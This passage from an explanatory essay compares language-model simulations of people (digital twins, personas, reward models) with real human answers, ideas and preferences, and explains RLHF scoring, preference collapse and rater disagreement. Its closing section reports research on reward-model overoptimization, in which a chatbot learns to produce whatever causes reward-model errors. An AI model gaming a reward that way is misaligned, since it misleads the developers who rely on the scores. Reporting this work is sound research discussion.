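**Ideological bias.** In the mega-study, twins accepted algorithms in hiring more readily than people did and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They were also more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more likely to think people can be trusted. They rated ideas as less creative when the ideas were labelled as coming from humans. The interview study found almost no overall lean to the left or right, but it tested conventional political attitudes, whereas some of the mega-study's clearest biases concern technology. Biases about technology could matter a great deal if an AI company used twins to find out what the public thinks of AI.

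**Twins can be too knowledgeable and logical to reproduce people's biases.** Before the mega-study, Toubia and colleagues ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number that someone has just seen to influence their next estimate. People estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or a low number. Nearly 99 per cent of the twins correctly answered 54, so the number they had seen made no difference. In the mega-study, twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an obviously inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

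People often stick with whatever option is preselected for them. Digital twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known 2003 experiment but not at all in a new experiment where people did show it. Peng and colleagues think the language model's training data probably included accounts of the 2003 experiment. This undermines the common practice of testing twins on classic experiments, since success may show only that the model has learned the published results.

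In the interview study, more personal data reduced the first two distortions but not excessive rationality. Participants played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Twins given interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no more accurately than twins given demographics, and neither was more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

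### Where personal data helps

The two projects got such different results from personal data largely because their questions differed. The General Social Survey asks about religion, work, family and politics, which people also talk about when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped directly with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about one question in ten and contained enough to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A small part of the transcript is enough to provide most of this information, since deleting 80 per cent of it at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

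Many questions in the mega-study were about how people would react to something specific that their earlier answers didn't cover. To test whether the data or the language model limited the twins' accuracy, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction method, on other participants' real answers to each new question. It used the same 500 earlier answers per person as the twins. Even when trained on 650 people, it reached a correlation of less than 0.29, or about 8 per cent of the variance. The twins' correlation of 0.20 therefore looks poor mainly because the earlier answers held little information about the new ones. XGBoost needed answers from roughly 180 people to match the twins, which were given no answers to the new questions.

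In the interview study, too, the twins were about as accurate as a conventional method. They were right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for a similar algorithm trained on other participants' answers. Fine-tuning an openly available language model on other participants' data raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Better models can therefore help somewhat, but the accuracy of the pharmacist's twin will depend mostly on whether somebody has asked her about something similar before.

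That dependence also limits what a twin can show about change. Zhang and Ma used surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic and gave the models different dates, descriptions of current events, or descriptions of invented events. This mostly had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 for one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models usually recognised the date in their prompt, but this didn't help them predict how people would answer at that time.

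### How the answers fit together

Researchers often care more about how answers relate to each other than about single answers. A personality test, for example, assumes that people who say they worry a lot will also tend to say they get tense easily. If answers are related differently in digital twins than in people, a test that works for people may measure something else in twins.

Zhang and Ma tested this for the five traits. The twins usually reproduced the broad grouping of questions into traits. But in every comparison with people, the strength of the link between question and trait differed significantly for more than half of the questions, and the link was often stronger in the twins. The interview study found that twins also combined political and social attitudes more predictably than people do. The average correlation between pairs of questions, ignoring its direction, was 0.12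 for people, 0.36 for twins given demographics and 0.21 for twins given interviews and surveys.

When Zhang and Ma forced the twins' answers into a realistic distribution afterwards, the correlations across people between the twins' answers and the actual humans' answers fell, much as the theory of random draws predicts.

Park and colleagues found that twins also exaggerate how strongly experiments affect people. Across five published experiments, twins given demographics overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 8.2, and twins given interviews and surveys by 4.9. The twins still ranked the effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, although five effects is a very small sample. A researcher who used these twins to plan a study would expect too large an effect and recruit far too few people.

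### Judging designs and editing text

Design teams often show people several versions of a web page and ask which they prefer. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) gave language models the same images used in 29 such tests by different organisations, which covered 78 choices and 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 picked the participants' favourite in 53 per cent of the choices. The newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65 per cent, an improvement that could be due to chance. Random picking would have scored below 50 per cent, because some choices had more than two options, but a design team relying on either model would still be misled very often.

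Simulating one person at a time made the results worse. When the prompt described the whole audience and asked for 20 answers at once, the spread of choices differed significantly from that of real people in 44 per cent of cases. When each prompt described one individual, the spread differed significantly in 91 per cent of cases, mostly because nearly every simulated person chose the same design. The individual descriptions were much less detailed than the questionnaire twins' 500 answers, so this is weak evidence about twins with that much detail.

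The study's more interesting results are the reasons that people and models gave. Real participants compared the designs and said what the whole page made them feel or want. The models praised buttons that were identical in every version, or called a design clear without explaining why. Some people objected to all the options, but the models never did. If the pharmacist dislikes every plan for her street, a model like this will pick one and explain its merits. The researchers all belong to UXtweak, which runs the platform where companies test designs on real people, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But their examples fit the concern that models capture preferences better than perspectives.

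*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested software that learns a user's writing style from her edits, and replacing people with a model reversed the practical conclusion. When GPT-4o played users who edited article summaries for an audience such as young children, the software seemed to work, since the simulated users had to change less after only one example. With real people, one version of the software brought no improvement. Another did, but its users were mostly deleting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou gave that result little weight and concluded that the software wasn't worth using.

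The simulated users rewrote text thoroughly and in a consistent style, which made their preferences easy to learn. Real people did as little as they could. For children's summaries, the simulated versions were almost twice as long as the human ones. The human trial was small, with 30 of 76 recruits left after exclusions, and the researchers excluded anyone who left the first summary unchanged. But simulated users never get tired or bored, which is plausibly a problem for any test of software meant for real people.

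### Models that write less like assistants

Many of these faults could come from the way developers turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that researchers should use the pretrained model from before that step, which has to allow for every kind of person who might be writing:

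p(reply | conversation) = sum over speakers of p(reply | speaker, conversation) × p(speaker | conversation).

Suppose 70 per cent of people who mention the plan to close the street are angry and the rest are pleased. If half of the angry people and a tenth of the pleased ones would mention traffic next, the model should mention traffic next with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Adding a sample of the pharmacist's writing to the prompt makes speakers like her more probable. Training the model as an assistant pushes it towards a single voice instead.

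In one test, a simulated user had a list of preferences for a day out, including outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how the user was. A real person and the pretrained model both replied that they were fine, but the assistant model asked for recommendations with outdoor seating. Across such conversations, assistant models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per turn as people did.

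Pretrained models sometimes go off topic, so Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a pretrained model writes several possible replies and an assistant model chooses one without editing it. This kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety and performed best overall. But they tested it on conversations rather than surveys, and measured how closely large sets of replies resembled human ones. The results therefore don't show whether a tandem model would give the pharmacist's answer more often than her current twin does. Kang and colleagues also concede that pretrained models contain too much knowledge because their training data includes Wikipedia. They are exploring a supervisor that lets a fact through only as often as the person would know it.

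With Centaur, published in 2025, Binz and colleagues tried to model human behaviour using experiments instead of text. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), they fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Critics replied that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of the mind, and pointed out that it can remember far longer strings of digits than people can.

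For twins, the more relevant test is whether Centaur helps predict a particular person's answers to new questions. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when run on Centaur than on GPT. This could be because Llama, which Centaur is built on, is a weaker model, or because surveys differ from the experiments Centaur was trained on. Either way, training on people's choices in 160 experiments didn't make up for the missing information about these people and these questions.

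### How well relatives do

People aren't very good at predicting each other either. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their representatives considered the same imaginary treatment decisions. The representatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them for the role or if they had discussed the patient's wishes together.

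That is close to the interview twins' 69.4 per cent, but the two figures aren't comparable. Guessing at random whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment is right half the time, while guessing on the General Social Survey questions scored only 35 per cent. The review does show that a predictor can be useful without matching a person's own consistency, since it might only have to predict a patient's choices better than their spouse would.

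Some ethicists have therefore proposed that doctors use a patient preference predictor. Rid and Wendler suggested in 2014 that it could estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. A decade later, Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, which would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts. This may be the strongest case for emulating an individual, because nobody can ask the patient. The alternative is to rely on relatives, who are distressed, sometimes stand to inherit, and are often wrong about what the patient would want.

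Digital twins can favour medical treatment more than the people they copy. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death to avoid a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent refused, compared with 4 per cent of their twins. The twins also approved of a surgeon's decision to operate regardless of the outcome, while people judged it more harshly when the operation failed. If a patient preference predictor were equally favourable to medicine, doctors would treat many patients who would have refused. Researchers could check for this by asking healthy people about such treatments now and comparing their answers with predictions from their relatives and their twins.

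## New ideas from people and from simulated people

Most tests of simulated people provide a list of answers, so they can't show whether a simulation would suggest something new. Decisions about an unconscious patient are similarly limited, because when a doctor asks what the patient would have wanted, the options are usually to accept a treatment or refuse it. To test whether simulations produce new ideas, researchers set open-ended tasks and compare the responses of people and models.

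Most of these studies measure collective diversity, which is how much the answers in a pool differ from one another, regardless of their quality. Residents could send a council 100 different plans for loading bays that would never work, or 100 copies of the same excellent plan, which would have no diversity. The council will probably adopt only one or two ideas, so it wants a pool varied enough to contain a few very good ones.

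To measure the spread, researchers usually convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The software that does this gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If one treats two lists as arrows a and b, their cosine similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The similarity between the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. A pool with a higher average similarity is less diverse.

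### Metaphors from people and their personas

The most direct comparison so far is a preprint by Dong and Yakura (2026), *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They recruited 644 people online, about half of them native English speakers and the rest speakers of 34 other languages. Each person wrote metaphors for the most boring class they had sat through, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or TV show they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in. Every answer had to state what the experience felt like and explain why.

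One group wrote without AI. A second group first saw five complete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group had to think of the metaphor themselves, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations for it. To stop people from secretly using a chatbot, the survey ended if they switched browser tabs twice.

The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor, without its explanation, and the other metaphors on the same topic.

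| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers, and independent raters found the two groups' metaphors about equally creative. When AI suggested metaphors, both groups' answers became more alike. When it suggested explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations became more alike. Dong and Yakura report that the non-native speakers' advantage in variety became undetectable when AI suggested the metaphors. The gap shrank from about 0.02 to under 0.01, but this change was too small to distinguish from chance.

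Dong and Yakura then tried to simulate the writers. They gave language models each person's age, sex, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and experience with AI, then the same four tasks. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the pools from people who had seen AI suggestions. The average similarity was about 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27b and 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

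With diversity measured as 1 minus similarity, Claude's personas scored 0.44 and people without AI scored about 0.59. The personas therefore had about three-quarters of the human diversity, which is consistent with the 75.3 per cent that Dong and Yakura report for the best simulation. People who saw AI suggestions kept over 90 per cent by the same measure, so replacing the writers reduced diversity considerably more than giving them AI ideas did.

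Two attempts to make the simulated answers more varied helped only partly. Some of the non-native speakers had worked with the AI in their own language. When their personas did the same and then translated the result, the similarity of Claude's answers fell to 0.53. The other attempt raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. Because a model chooses among tens of thousands of words and pieces of words, a higher temperature also makes thousands of nonsensical choices more likely. In most cases, the similarity stopped falling at around 0.50. GPT-4o mini's fell below that at temperature 2, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

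Dong and Yakura preregistered the human experiment but not the simulation. Their claim that every choice favoured the simulation is too strong, because their personas had no memories. When 644 people describe the messiest room they ever lived in, each can think of a different real room. Digital twins built from long interviews might therefore do better. The raters never saw the simulated metaphors, so the study doesn't show whether these were individually better or worse than the human ones.

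### Why people accept help that narrows the pool

AI suggestions had a similar effect in an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults, and let some request ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

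Writers who could request up to five ideas produced stories that readers rated 8.1 per cent more novel and 9.0 per cent more useful. "Useful" meant suitable for the audience and likely to make a publishable book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. Their stories became 10.7 per cent more novel, while the best scorers gained almost nothing.

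But the stories also became more similar to each other. The increase was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser still compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI's ideas but readers end up with a narrower range of stories.

The metaphor experiment shows the same conflict. Suggested metaphors raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points out of 100. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas raise the quality of the weakest ideas in a pool but not of the best. That fits the results for non-native speakers, for whom only the weakest metaphors improved. It doesn't fit the results for native speakers, for whom the weakest metaphors improved by 7.5 points and the best by 4.5.

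Non-native speakers gained little from suggested explanations, the kind of help that preserves diversity, so they would have little personal reason to choose it. In a consultation like Camden's, where AI tools help residents take part, it may therefore matter whether the tools suggest opinions or only help with wording. Even a tool that suggests opinions could make the pool of opinions more varied if it brought in enough people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

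### Asking several models, or several personas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several companies' models instead of one adds less variety than one would expect. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

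These figures look less alarming given how similar answers can be even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, though they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea in each answer. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70, and 20 per cent of them were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of all pairs were above 0.8. So the models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

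Jiang and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions. In their best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models the same request, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might do it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. This makes Dong and Yakura's comparison more valuable, since they had human answers to the same questions and took some care to exclude any written by AI.

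Giving one model different personas seems to vary its opinions more than raising the temperature does. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested this on seven models with 100 questions on topics such as religion, gender and the economy. Another model split each answer into opinions, and Yao measured how far apart these were. A single sentence giving the persona's occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", provided most of the gain on most models. It increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as the best low-compute alternative. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives each had almost no effect.

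Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation didn't reliably help, and three of the models then gave less varied opinions. Yao suggests that the extra details may push the model towards a stereotype. Using more personas widened the range of opinions more than describing each one in greater detail did. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, between 59 and 82 per cent of the types of opinion in one group had no match in another. Some of this is chance, since about 30 per cent of types had no match even between random halves of the answers a model gave without a persona.

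The format also affected which opinions the personas gave. Yao interviewed some personas individually, with follow-up questions, and put others in a group discussion. After allowing for chance, about half of the types of opinion in each format were missing from the other. Personas increased the number of types by 82 per cent in interviews but only 15 per cent in discussions, possibly because the simulated participants drifted towards agreement. A council that simulates residents should therefore probably use many short personas and more than one format. But Yao didn't compare the opinions with those of real people, so some of the extra types could be opinions that hardly anyone holds.

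### What embedding distance misses

All these results depend on embeddings, which capture ideas only roughly. "Close the street until nine" and "close the street from nine" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they are opposite proposals. Two descriptions of the same problem in different words may have less similar embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea.

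Average similarity also hides rare ideas. Suppose 99 residents give exactly the same answer and the pharmacist gives one with a similarity of 0 to theirs. Of the 4,950 pairs of answers, 4,851 have a similarity of 1 and 99 have a similarity of 0, so the average is 0.98. The average could also be 0.98 if all 100 residents gave the same answer in slightly different words, so the council can't tell from it whether the pool contains the one suggestion it hadn't thought of.

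A model's answers can spread out in embedding space without containing more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images that avoid clichés, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings nearly tripled. But when a language model labelled the ideas in the answers, the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified did fall, from 48 to about 35 per cent.

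Dong and Yakura's comparison is more reliable than most because their people and personas did the same tasks in the same format. A shared writing style could still make the simulated metaphors look more alike than their ideas are, and nobody has counted how many different ideas each group produced.

### Prompts that bring back variety

Much of the missing variety is still in the model, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recover some of it in *Verbalized Sampling* by changing the prompt. When a user asks for a joke about coffee, the model tends to give the most typical one, which they attribute partly to training on human preferences. They instead ask for five jokes and the probability of each, and the most typical reply to that request is a varied list.

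The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and people also rated the results higher. It recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, the usual prompt kept producing states such as California and Texas. The new prompt gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text. However, an opinion may be much more or less common in training text than among residents.

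The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. Another approach is to have the model reason in several languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in a model's answers. This fits the improvement from native-language personas in the metaphor study.

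Dong and Yakura didn't try asking for several answers at once, so their 75.3 per cent may not be the most today's models can do. Even a 1.6-fold increase would, in theory, put Claude's personas above the human writers. But Zhang and colleagues compared their method with asking one model the same thing repeatedly. Personas already provide some variety, so combining them with the method might add much less. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that most evaluations measure either diversity or quality, not both, so a remedy could look successful because it produces strange answers that nobody would want.

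### Research ideas that experts call novel

Perhaps the best evidence that models can contribute new ideas comes from science. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited over 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average novelty scores as 5.64 for AI ideas and 4.84 for human ones.

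The AI system achieved this partly by generating 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removing duplicates, and ranking the rest in a tournament. This is a good way to find ideas, and few people would have the patience for it. It also shows why a model's ideas can lack diversity as a group and still include an excellent one, if the model makes enough attempts and has a way to recognise the good ones.

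But the AI ideas did less well when people carried them out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent roughly 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and experts had written the other 19. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, including on novelty, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. On many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

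A likely reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. The final ranking is uncertain because there were only 43 projects. The AI ideas also date from 2024, and newer models may well produce better ones. Still, the result shows that even experts can't reliably recognise a good new idea by reading it, which is a problem for any study that relies on ratings of novelty.

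### Whether the model has the ideas that people would have had

Models may produce excellent new ideas that differ from the ones people would have suggested. Suppose residents come up with 40 different ideas for the shopping street and a model comes up with 60, with 25 ideas appearing on both lists. The model has 35 ideas that no resident thought of, and it may score higher on diversity. It has also missed 15 of the residents' ideas, and neither a diversity score nor a novelty rating would show this.

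A fair test would compare those 15 with the number that a second group of residents would miss, because people have different ideas on different occasions, just as they change their answers to surveys. The model would be a decent substitute for consulting more residents if the second group missed 14, but a poor one if the group missed 5.

The studies above didn't run this test. Yao's method of counting opinions with no match in another pool would suit it well, but Yao only compared simulated pools with each other. Dong and Yakura have published their data, including metaphors from real people, so somebody could use it for a similar test. The results might not carry over to town planning, because a metaphor can be new without being useful, and a council mainly needs suggestions that solve a problem.

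Models will probably do best at ideas that depend on general knowledge. Shops often receive deliveries in the early morning, so a model could easily suggest closing the street from nine o'clock without any data about the pharmacist. If it did, the council would lose nothing by getting the idea from the model instead of from her.

However, the council couldn't learn from the model that her medicines arrive at eight unless that fact was in its data. If the van came at half past nine, the same suggestion would be useless to her. If the council asked the model for more ideas, it might get closing times of nine, ten and eleven, but it would have no way to know which suited the street.

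A council could ask residents for their ideas before showing them the model's list. If they saw the list first, the pharmacist might choose a suggestion from it and never mention the van.

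## Models of human preference used to train AI systems

If the council asked a chatbot to list the arguments for and against closing the street, the answer would depend on a model of human judgement. Developers train most chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Reward models are probably the most widely deployed emulation of human judgement. Each one pools the choices of everyone who rated answers for the developer, whereas a digital twin copies one person.

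### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, as Xiao, Li and colleagues explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers train a reward model on these choices. It can then score millions of answers that nobody has read, while the developers adjust the language model to get higher scores.

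Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. If 90 per cent prefer A, the gap is ln 9, about 2.2. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, usually with a method that relies on the same formula.

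### What one score leaves out

A gap of 0.41 could equally mean that everybody slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B on a whim, or that 60 per cent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

The gap between the scores also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to 60 per cent of people, and B is worth 10 points more than A to the other 40 per cent. B is then worth 3.4 points more on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1), but A gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the percentages alone can't reveal such cases. Under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how many of each.

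With more than two answers, a reward model becomes a voting system. Suppose a chatbot writes one answer for closing the street, one against, and one that is balanced. Three raters rank the answer for closure first, the balanced one second, and the one against last. Two raters rank the balanced answer first, the one against second, and the one for closure last.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average share | Majorities won |
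|---|---|---|---|
| For closure | 60% (balanced), 60% (against) | 60% | 2 |
| Balanced | 40% (for), 100% (against) | 70% | 1 |
| Against closure | 40% (for), 0% (balanced) | 20% | 0 |

With enough data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the other answers. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. The balanced answer therefore wins, although most raters prefer the one for closure. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic complaint about this rule is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate. But many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which makes the answer for closure win. Whoever prepares the data therefore chooses between the two results, perhaps without noticing, although a council could defend either.

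The result can also depend on how many similar answers the chatbot writes. If it writes four versions of the balanced answer, and raters are indifferent between them, each version's average share falls to 58 per cent, and the answer in favour of closure comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. They also report provable cases in which a real reward model, because it scores all answers with the same set of parameters, ranks one answer above another that every rater preferred.

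### How training exaggerates a majority

When developers train a language model to get high scores, they also penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour, since it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(r/β).

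Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A, that the reward model has learned this perfectly, and that the language model starts out equally likely to give A or B. If β is 1, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to 1, so the language model gives A 60 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time. The table also shows what happens if the model starts out favouring one answer.

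| How often the model gave A before training | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Only one of these nine results matches the 60 per cent who prefer A. With no penalty, the system would choose A every time, even if only 51 per cent preferred it. The reward model is perfect in this example, so it doesn't cause these errors.

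Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They compared pairs of answers from two fairly small models, which had usually started out giving one answer a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the answers differed in length. They propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and in theory makes the model give each answer exactly as often as the reward model predicts people prefer it. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29 and 41 per cent, but they didn't measure the mismatch between the language model and people.

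Whether a chatbot should exaggerate a majority preference depends largely on whether raters disagree because some of them are wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If A contains the right dose of a medicine and the other 40 per cent were too hurried to check, the chatbot should give A every time. If A is merely shorter, a chatbot that always gives A never gives the other 40 per cent the answer they prefer.

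### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers classified the causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences in length contributed to about 40 per cent of the sampled disagreements. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent of the sampled disagreements in the two datasets, respectively.

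Standard reward models scored the two responses in these contested pairs about as far apart as in pairs where raters agreed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on every rater's vote instead of the majority's. In theory, training on every vote should have narrowed the gaps for contested pairs, so the models apparently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

However, not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have a weak preference, or none, and answer because the task requires it. Other raters overlook things. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked long research reports. They agreed 63 per cent of the time at first, and about 85 per cent after discussing their disagreements. Some of that increase may be due to politeness, but much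 of it is presumably due to annotators noticing what a colleague had seen.

Who does the rating also matters. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 2,885 pairs of answers on which experts agreed among themselves and so did ordinary paid raters. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of the pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and the other differences involved ties. Both groups ranked the six AI models that wrote the answers in the same order, so a developer who only wants to know which of the six people like best could hire either group. But a reward model learns from the individual verdicts, and Jha estimates that even the overall order would change 86 per cent of the time with ten models.

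Most preference datasets don't record who gave which rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does, for 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked to 21 language models about topics of their choice, often controversial ones. The models' rankings depended on where the raters lived. One small model from the Llama family fell seven places when only ratings from people in Asia were counted, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven when only ratings from people in Africa were. Part of this variation is noise, because the regional samples are fairly small.

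PRISM also shows that a model chosen by a narrow group can be worse for people outside it. The researchers repeatedly let 100 randomly chosen Americans pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how much everyone else liked it. When all 100 were white, the result for the population as a whole was no worse than with a representative group, and looked slightly better, but it was worse for people who weren't white. Americans chose even the most popular model at most 45 per cent of the time when they saw it next to three others.

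Reward models seem to favour the same groups even when different developers train them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven openly available reward models questions from Pew's surveys, converted their scores for each possible answer into percentages, and compared these with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the South with less formal education, whereas the digital twins in the mega-study did better for the highly educated. Telling the models which group to represent didn't remove the pattern. However, these are older models, and their scores were not designed to be read as opinion percentages. A model with nearly even percentages would match the most divided groups, regardless of what it had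 learned about their views.

### What accuracy figures measure

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer that a benchmark labels as better. Elle notes that current models score above 95 per cent on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025.

Neither figure shows how well reward models predict individual people's preferences. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, no model can match a randomly chosen rater more than 60 per cent of the time. A model can score 95 per cent on a benchmark only if nearly all the benchmark's pairs have a clear winner. Using such pairs is a sensible way to test whether a reward model can identify wrong answers, but it excludes the pairs people disagree on, where a single score per answer is most misleading.

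Newer benchmarks cover specialised work, where clear winners are rarer. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. When people rejudged 5 per cent of the pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed with those verdicts about 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that scored 90 per cent would match the benchmark's labels more often than these people did. It might have learned the experts' shared standard without their occasional mistakes, or it might have learned quirks of the labelling.

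### Optimizing without asking again

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail when a developer searches for the answer with the highest score. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top answer will score about 2.5 points above average entirely because of error. With enough training, the chatbot may learn to produce whatever causes such errors, and its answers then look less and less like the ones the raters saw.

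In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when answers are optimized against a model of human preferences. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they optimized harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Making the small models bigger or training them on more ratings delayed the fall. The result is useful, but it rests on a model's ratings rather than people's.

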